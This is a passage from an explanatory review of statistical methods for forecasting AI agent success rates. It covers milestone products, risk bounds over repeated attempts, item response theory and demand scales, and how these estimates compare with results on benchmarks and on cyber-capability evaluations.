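*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) studies the method as a *Monte Carlo estimator*, a procedure that estimates a probability from repeated random trials. It proves that, if the milestones are necessary steps, the product of milestone rates is never a noisier estimate than the success rate over the same number of complete attempts.

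Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 10% success rate, so that 1% of complete attempts succeed. In 100 complete attempts, about ten pass the first milestone, and there is a 37% chance that none passes both. The standard error of the estimated success rate is 1.0 percentage point. Testing each milestone separately with 100 runs and multiplying the two measured rates reduces the standard error to 0.43 points.

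To look for bias, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ten short tasks with two to eight milestones, making 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 runs at each milestone. They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. They then graded the complete attempts in two ways, first requiring the right answer at every milestone in order, and then looking only at the final answer:

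| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone passed | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Follow clues through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of a gas | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

The measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task under the first kind of grading, but for seven under the second. The method underestimated success on all seven. Two of those rates were within two points of the interval's upper limit, which is less than their sampling error, but the method was off by 40 points on the folder task and 35 on the gas task.

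Much of the underestimate comes from runs that finish the task without passing every milestone. In the folder task, 33 of the 100 complete attempts reached the right final answer but failed the stricter grading. An agent may do the steps in another order or use a method the testers didn't foresee. In one calculation, the testers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. An agent may also skip a milestone by guessing. One intermediate answer had only 12 possible values, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess it one time in 12.

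These tasks were highly sequential, which should suit the method. An agent repairing a large program can usually fix the faults in more than one order, so estimates based on a fixed list of milestones would miss more of its successes, and would understate the danger if the task were a dangerous one.

The estimate can depend as much on the state from which each milestone is attempted as on the list of milestones. The program-changing task was the hardest of the ten and had the largest relative error. Only seven runs passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor, so the second milestone was harder for any run that continued from them. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, above both measured rates. Starting from a human-written solution can also make an estimate too low, because the agent misses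 what it would have learned on the way, such as which files matter and which commands fail.

Phuong and colleagues had a second method for milestones that a model never passed. The model suggests several next actions, and an expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first useful one. Picking the action at position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even picking the top suggestion halves the estimate, so an agent whose top suggestion was picked for ten actions in a row would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. On the gas task, Højmark and colleagues got an estimate of 0.2% with this method, although the model's actual success rate was 91%.

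### Repeated attempts with and without saved progress

An upper bound on an agent's chance of success in one attempt can be misleading about its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. If an agent succeeds on average once in 2,700 complete attempts, a thousand independent attempts have a 31% chance of including at least one success.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. They consider a *campaign*, a series of attempts, each at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all the milestones in a row to finish. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it loses only that attempt.

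If an agent must pass four milestones in ten attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that four particular attempts all succeed is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. If a failure restarts the task, the four successes must be consecutive. Such a run can start at any of the first seven attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most 7 in 100 million. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the successes can be any four of the ten attempts. There are 210 ways to choose them, so the chance of finishing is at most about 2 in a million.

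For k milestones with success rates p₁ to pₖ and B attempts, the two bounds are

- Every failure restarts the task: (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ
- Progress is kept: [B!/(k!(B − k)!)] × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The difference grows quickly. The next table gives the chance of passing four milestones at 1% each if attempts are independent:

| Attempts | Failures restart the task | Progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
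| 10 | 7 in 100 million | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles a small risk if each attempt starts over, but multiplies it by about 16 if progress is saved, because the chance of passing each of the four milestones roughly doubles. Many tasks fall between these two cases. For example, an agent may keep an account it has opened but lose an unfinished program when its session ends.

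### Certifying safety from failures alone

A developer might want 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing a dangerous task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts would stay within that limit, given the "Implement paper" record. If every milestone had a success rate of 8.8%, forty failures in a row would occur only 2.5% of the time, so it is implausible that every milestone has a higher rate. At 8.8%, the restart formula gives a risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures are enough evidence for only ten attempts.

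In long campaigns, the amount of testing needed depends even more on whether failures restart the task. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester needs about 1,200 failures and no successes if failures restart the task, or about 16 million failures and no successes if progress is kept.

Rare events can also be forecast without milestones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of many queries would make a model produce a harmful response. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This method requires a way to measure the small probabilities for individual queries.

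### When one hidden factor decides every milestone

All these certificates can fail if the milestones share a cause of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two milestones and two attempts, in which the agent keeps its progress. A single hidden factor, perhaps whether the user has found instructions that work, makes every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns and every attempt fail in the rest. A tester who starts a fresh campaign for each run will measure a 1% success rate at each milestone and predict 1 in 10,000 for the task, but the true rate is 1%, a hundred times higher.

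The true chain rule works in this case because an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second. The prepared start loses that information because it puts agents at the second milestone that could never have passed the first. Continuing from the agent's own successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, would preserve the information if the hidden factor is in the saved run.

To rule out such cases, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rely on a *transport assumption* that, whatever has happened so far in a campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate from the prepared state. This is a one-sided form of the transfer premise, because the certificate remains valid if the agent does worse in the real task than in the test. Testing from prepared states cannot check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts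 would violate it. The certificates also require that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route, so the problems in the ten short tasks apply here too.

Testers could check part of the assumption by comparing prepared states with states that agents reach. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) describes a suitable design, though it uses the design to find out what training has improved. One version of an agent acts up to a chosen point, and different versions then continue from the same state. In a cooking task, one version might leave raw beef in the wrong cabinet, while another leaves cooked beef on the table. The second has made the rest of the task easier, even if both are equally good at finishing from the same state.

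### Step-level and end-to-end success on the same tasks

The milestone method is hardest to check on tasks where agents rarely succeed, which is where testers need it most. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking the Residual* that when the forecast is near zero, seeing every attempt fail is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. The useful comparisons between forecasts and results come from harmless tasks that agents complete fairly often.

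Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested seven models on 100 chains of related software bugs, nearly all with three bugs each. In one condition, the testers put correct fixes for the earlier bugs in place before each new bug, which amounts to a prepared start. In the other, the agent kept building on its own code. These are the average success rates for agents that summarised long conversations to save space:

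| Starting point for each bug | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 58% | 66% | 68% | 26% |
| The agent's own earlier code | 60% | 35% | 21% | 4% |

Working continuously, these agents fixed every bug in 19% of chains. The milestone method would have overestimated that rate by about seven percentage points, though it had underestimated success on the ten short tasks. An incomplete early fix often left out code needed to fix a later bug, while the prepared starting code always included it.

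The product of the in-context rates is much less accurate, because those rates include chains in which an earlier fix had failed. Agents fixed the third bug in 21% of chains and all the bugs in 19%, so they rarely fixed the third without fixing the first two. The exact numbers may not hold for other bugs, because the researchers kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs from correct starts.

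*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop on longer programming projects. Agents scored above 80% when they attempted pieces of work separately, but at most 38% when they worked continuously. These scores are averages over the pieces, so they don't show how often an agent would finish a whole project.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on linked requests to simulated online services, the prediction is instead too low. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the parts when it attempted them separately, which predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-part chains, but it completed 72.7%. One reason is that the grader checks only the final part and the earlier parts it depends on, so an agent can skip some of the 20. Successful runs on these chains typically made only 14 calls. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that can handle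 the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones.

Many other benchmarks report the average share of steps completed, which is not a milestone success rate. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), agents completed about 70% of the steps in a set of research projects but at most 3% of the projects. One fault can lower the average several times. If a model fails to load, for instance, every later measurement of it fails too. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which covers office work in business software, agents passed 23% to 44% of checks and completed under 4% of tasks. One agent passed 80% of the checks in a task but failed it, partly because it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the error and tried to correct it, but didn't check that the correction had worked.

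The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a task much closer to a dangerous one, a 32-step simulated attack on an undefended company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An agent that gets stuck at step 18 never tries the steps after it, so 22 out of 32 is not a success rate per step. Treating it as one would predict one success in about 160,000 attempts. If all steps came in order and were equally hard, an average of 22 would imply a success rate of 97.6% per step and 46% for the whole attack. The same calculation gives a 22% success rate on the whole attack for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. Ten attempts are too few to show that either forecast is wrong.

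A model may also fail every attempt because the testers allowed it too little compute. No model finished this attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A record of complete failures can go out of date within weeks, too. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, but a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published about a month later.

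## Statistical models of skills and task demands

Milestone success rates apply only to the task on which testers measured them. Predicting success on a task that no agent has attempted requires measurements that carry over from other tasks. Examiners face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams, and one solution is to place the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties on a common scale.

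### Abilities instead of accuracies

*Item response theory* gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker succeeds on an item 50% of the time if their ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% if it is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Adding harder items lowers raw accuracy but not a good estimate of ability, θ.

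Ordinary item response theory estimates each item's difficulty from past results on that item, so it cannot predict accuracy on an item that nobody has tried. The *linear logistic test model* instead calculates difficulty as a weighted sum of the item's demands, such as how much searching and arithmetic it requires, so it can make predictions for new combinations of demands. But the model gives each test-taker only one ability, so it ranks items in the same order of difficulty for everyone. It therefore cannot represent cases where one agent is good at arithmetic but bad at searching and another is the opposite.

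### Compensatory and conjunctive models

Multidimensional models give each test-taker several abilities. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. With two equally weighted abilities,

P = σ((θ₁ + θ₂)/2 − b)

In a *conjunctive* model, the task requires both skills, and their probabilities multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

In 1980, the psychologist Susan Embretson, then publishing as Susan Whitely, introduced a model of this second kind, the *multicomponent latent trait model*. It suits items such as verbal analogies, where a test-taker must work out the rule connecting two words and then choose the answer that fits that rule.

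Suppose one agent has abilities of 3 in arithmetic and −1 in searching, and another has 1 in both. With all difficulties at zero, the models predict:

| Abilities | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 73% | 95% × 27% = 26% |
| (1, 1) | 73% | 73% × 73% = 53% |

The right model depends on whether the task lets one skill compensate for another. An agent that can recognise a person by face or by voice can use whichever is clearer, so those skills compensate for each other. Even perfect arithmetic does not help an invoice agent that cannot find the price, because the task requires both skills.

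Embretson's model is the product rule applied to one test-taker and one item at a time. It therefore allows for items that are hard in several ways at once, which the product of average accuracies does not. Within a single item, it still relies on the independence and transfer premises.

To distinguish the conjunctive model from the compensatory one, testers need to run systems with uneven abilities, such as the agent with abilities of 3 and −1, on tasks that require both skills. If both abilities always equal the same number t, the conjunctive model predicts σ(t)², and a compensatory curve, σ(1.2t − 1.1), stays within two percentage points of that for every t from −1 to 3. Scoring the components of each item separately also helps, because the conjunctive model then makes a specific prediction for the whole item.

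*Cognitive diagnostic models* use a table, called a *Q-matrix*, that lists the skills each item needs. The simplest conjunctive version assumes that a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. Test-takers with every skill an item needs answer it correctly except for occasional slips, and the rest answer correctly only by guessing. A forecaster can apply the model to new combinations of the listed skills, but its predictions can be wrong if a task needs a skill missing from the table, just as they can when a list of components is incomplete.

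### Measurement layouts

In an early application to AI, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) explicitly multiplied skills together. They studied 68 agents from a competition in a simulated 3D arena, where the agents had to find and reach a reward. They described each of 69 tasks by the reward's size, distance and position.

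The model, a *measurement layout*, gives each agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a bias towards left or right, and a level of noise. It uses a logistic curve to turn each ability into a probability of success on the corresponding part of the task. It then multiplies the two probabilities, because an agent that cannot see the reward gains nothing from moving well. It estimates these values for each agent from that agent's results alone, so adding new agents does not change them.

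To test the forecasts, Burden and colleagues randomly held out 20% of the tasks and repeated this 15 times. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, the model predicted the results more accurately than the agent's average success rate did. The held-out tasks were new items of a familiar kind, although some may by chance have combined size and distance in a new way. Beating the average also does not show that multiplying is better than adding. Most of the agents could not have settled that question, because navigation and visual ability rose together across the group.

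A second experiment showed that the model can misjudge abilities when the list of features is incomplete. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another team tried to recover those abilities from the agents' results on a test of *object permanence*, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. One agent understood object permanence only in tasks with cups. The model had no feature for cups, so it classified the agent as lacking the ability altogether. It also failed to detect agents that faked the ability with a simple trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

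### General demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to language models. Its system, ADeLe, rates any question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and identifying relevant information, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated well with ratings that five people had agreed on (0.86 on average).

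A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% accuracy on the relevant questions. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its average accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

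For forecasting, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. It received the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table shows how well the forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages that give more weight to stronger models:

| Held out for testing | Demand levels | Llama fine-tuned on the questions | Word statistics | Only familiarity, length and guessability |
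|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The demand levels were most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasts based on them lost less accuracy than those from the two methods that work from the text. On new benchmarks, the forecast probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. Forecasts for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more than most, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

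Held-out benchmarks are a harder test than held-out random questions, and some of them probably contained new combinations of demands. But the results do not distinguish new combinations from familiar ones in a new format. A direct test would be to train the predictor on questions that need difficult logic or specialist knowledge, but not both, and then test it on questions that need both.

Ten easy additions, marked as correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one, although each needs the same arithmetic. ADeLe records this difference on one of its 18 scales, "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. ADeLe thus treats the accumulation of errors as a separate demand, much as time-horizon curves do.

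Zhou and colleagues also made forecasts without a trained predictor, and the results bear on whether skills multiply. They turned the difference between ability and demand on each scale into a probability, then combined the probabilities using different kinds of average. The geometric mean, which ranks questions the same way a product would, scored 0.738. The ordinary mean scored 0.741, and a compromise between the two scored 0.757. These differences are small, and the comparison puts multiplication at a disadvantage because the formula includes a factor for guessability. As written, that factor is zero for any question nobody could guess, which makes the whole product zero however able the model is.

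### Models, scaffolds and agent behaviour

ADeLe's questions involve little interaction, but agents also depend on their *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave models and scaffolds separate abilities and added them:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b_task)

They predicted the difficulty of new programming tasks from the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. They also tested the formula on agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data, but never together. The formula beat a forecast that gave every agent the task's average success rate.

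This does test new combinations, but of an agent's parts rather than a task's demands. The formula is compensatory, so a good scaffold can make up for a weak model. It also cannot represent a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another, or an agent that has unusual difficulty with a particular mixture of demands. Ge and colleagues' full set of features includes the solution, so it is available only for tasks that somebody has already solved.

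In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' scores on ability tests predict how well they perform as agents. They scored 15 models on seven abilities, including reasoning, use of knowledge and selection of information, and on seven operations in simulated banking tasks, such as choosing the next action and recovering from an error. To test their predictions, they held out each family of models in turn. The ability scores predicted all seven operations better than the average of the other models did, but left much of the variation unexplained.

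The individual results are hard to explain with either kind of statistical model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven ability tests but lower on all seven operations. For example, Gemini scored 40% on choosing actions, while Claude scored 58%. No formula in which higher ability scores always raise the prediction can produce this result from these seven scores alone, whether it adds or multiplies them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within four points of each other on every ability test, but GPT-5.5 scored 38% on recovering from errors and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61%.

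Either the tests missed abilities that banking tasks need, or the models differ in their tendencies as well as their abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explores the second possibility and uses ADeLe's demand ratings to help measure such tendencies. Guo and colleagues could forecast a model's success on the banking tasks better by adding its operation scores, but those scores come from the same runs as the results, so they aren't available in advance. The predictor was tested on new models but not on a new kind of task.

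### Forecasts from one general score

A simpler approach gives each system a single number for general ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two such measures. One was the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% in earlier work. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers.

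One study fitted a straight line from release date to a general score, either a benchmark sum or Elo, and an S-shaped curve from that score to each benchmark. In tests on past data from 38 models, the typical error for the best models of each period was 8 percentage points with the benchmark sum and 9.5 with Elo. The study used Elo for its main forecasts because it was available for nearly all leading models.

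Researchers predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents with a simple scaffold would solve 54%. Some of them expected the actual scores to be higher because the forecasts did not account for gains from longer reasoning, according to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

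The forecasts missed in opposite directions. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores published by then, so the first forecast was about six points too high. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal scaffold, the same model solved about 74%, some 20 points above the second forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, so that comparison is rough. But they had predicted a gap of 33 points between good and simple scaffolds, and the actual gap was closer to seven. Newer models apparently needed less help from their scaffolds, a change that a curve fitted to older models could not capture. The curve for the best agents also had a ceiling of 100%, which is too high if some tasks have faulty tests.

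An error of six points is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. Averages are easier to predict than scores on particular tasks because the prediction errors for individual tasks partly cancel out. Pimpale and colleagues cite David Owen's finding that computing power predicted total performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks. *PACE* (2026) similarly predicts scores on agent benchmarks from questions that cost less to run and need no agent.

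Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 35%, although no task has a success rate near that. Repeating a benchmark's tasks measures the agent's average on that benchmark more precisely, but gives no information about tasks outside it. With 100 randomly chosen tasks and unlimited attempts at each, the estimated average for the wider population of tasks would still have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

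A general score is also a weak predictor for tasks that combine skills, because the agents with abilities (3, −1) and (1, 1) get the same score. A general score based on AutomationBench would likewise give Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same forecast for every task, although Gemini failed most of the tasks that Opus solved. Chance differences between attempts probably explain some of this difference in which tasks they solved, but perhaps not all of it.

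The statistical methods behind general scores also rely on differences between systems, so they can miss a skill that every system has or that every system lacks. The ADeLe Team argues in a 2026 article that this is one reason why such studies disagree on whether language models have one, two or three underlying abilities. For example, if no current model can combine two particular skills, the models' benchmark scores will not show that this ability is missing.

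### Scales, samples and changing abilities

ADeLe avoids that problem by fixing its scales in advance, but people chose the scales and defined their levels by human performance. A question belongs at level 3 if there is a better than 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 would answer it correctly. Questions that are hard for people may be easy for a language model, and vice versa. None of the 18 scales covers conflicts between two simple instructions, such as the one that apparently made Claude 3.5 Sonnet break the line-length limit.

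The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters little if a trained predictor can find the useful ones. The results support this for prediction, since using only six of the 19 measures lowered the scores by three points or less, to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. But if quite different lists of scales predict about equally well, a forecaster can't safely conclude that a low score on one scale explains a failure.

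Some proposals rely on human judgment to assess task demands as well. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) asks experts how important each ability is for a job and uses their ratings to weight an agent's abilities, but sets no minimum level for any ability. An agent could therefore score high overall even if one ability, such as reading the rules on whom to notify, is too weak for the job.

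The number of systems is another limit. Guo and colleagues had 15 models from eight families, and each forecast needed seven weights and a constant. Their method keeps the weights small, which reduces the risk of fitting noise, but 15 models are too few to also estimate how each pair of abilities interacts. ADeLe does not need many systems because it has 16,108 answers from each one. But its 18 scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion demand profiles, so any forecast for a new profile depends on assumptions about how the demands combine.

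An ability estimate describes a model in a particular setup. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use that model solved 62%, or 3.3 times the odds of success. If scaffolds worked as Ge and colleagues' formula assumes, and all tasks were equally difficult, the same change would raise another model from 10% to 27%. The gap between scaffolds has since narrowed, which suggests that the benefit varies between models. A forecaster who changes the prompt, the tools or the time allowed should therefore retest the model on a sample of tasks before reusing the old ability estimates.
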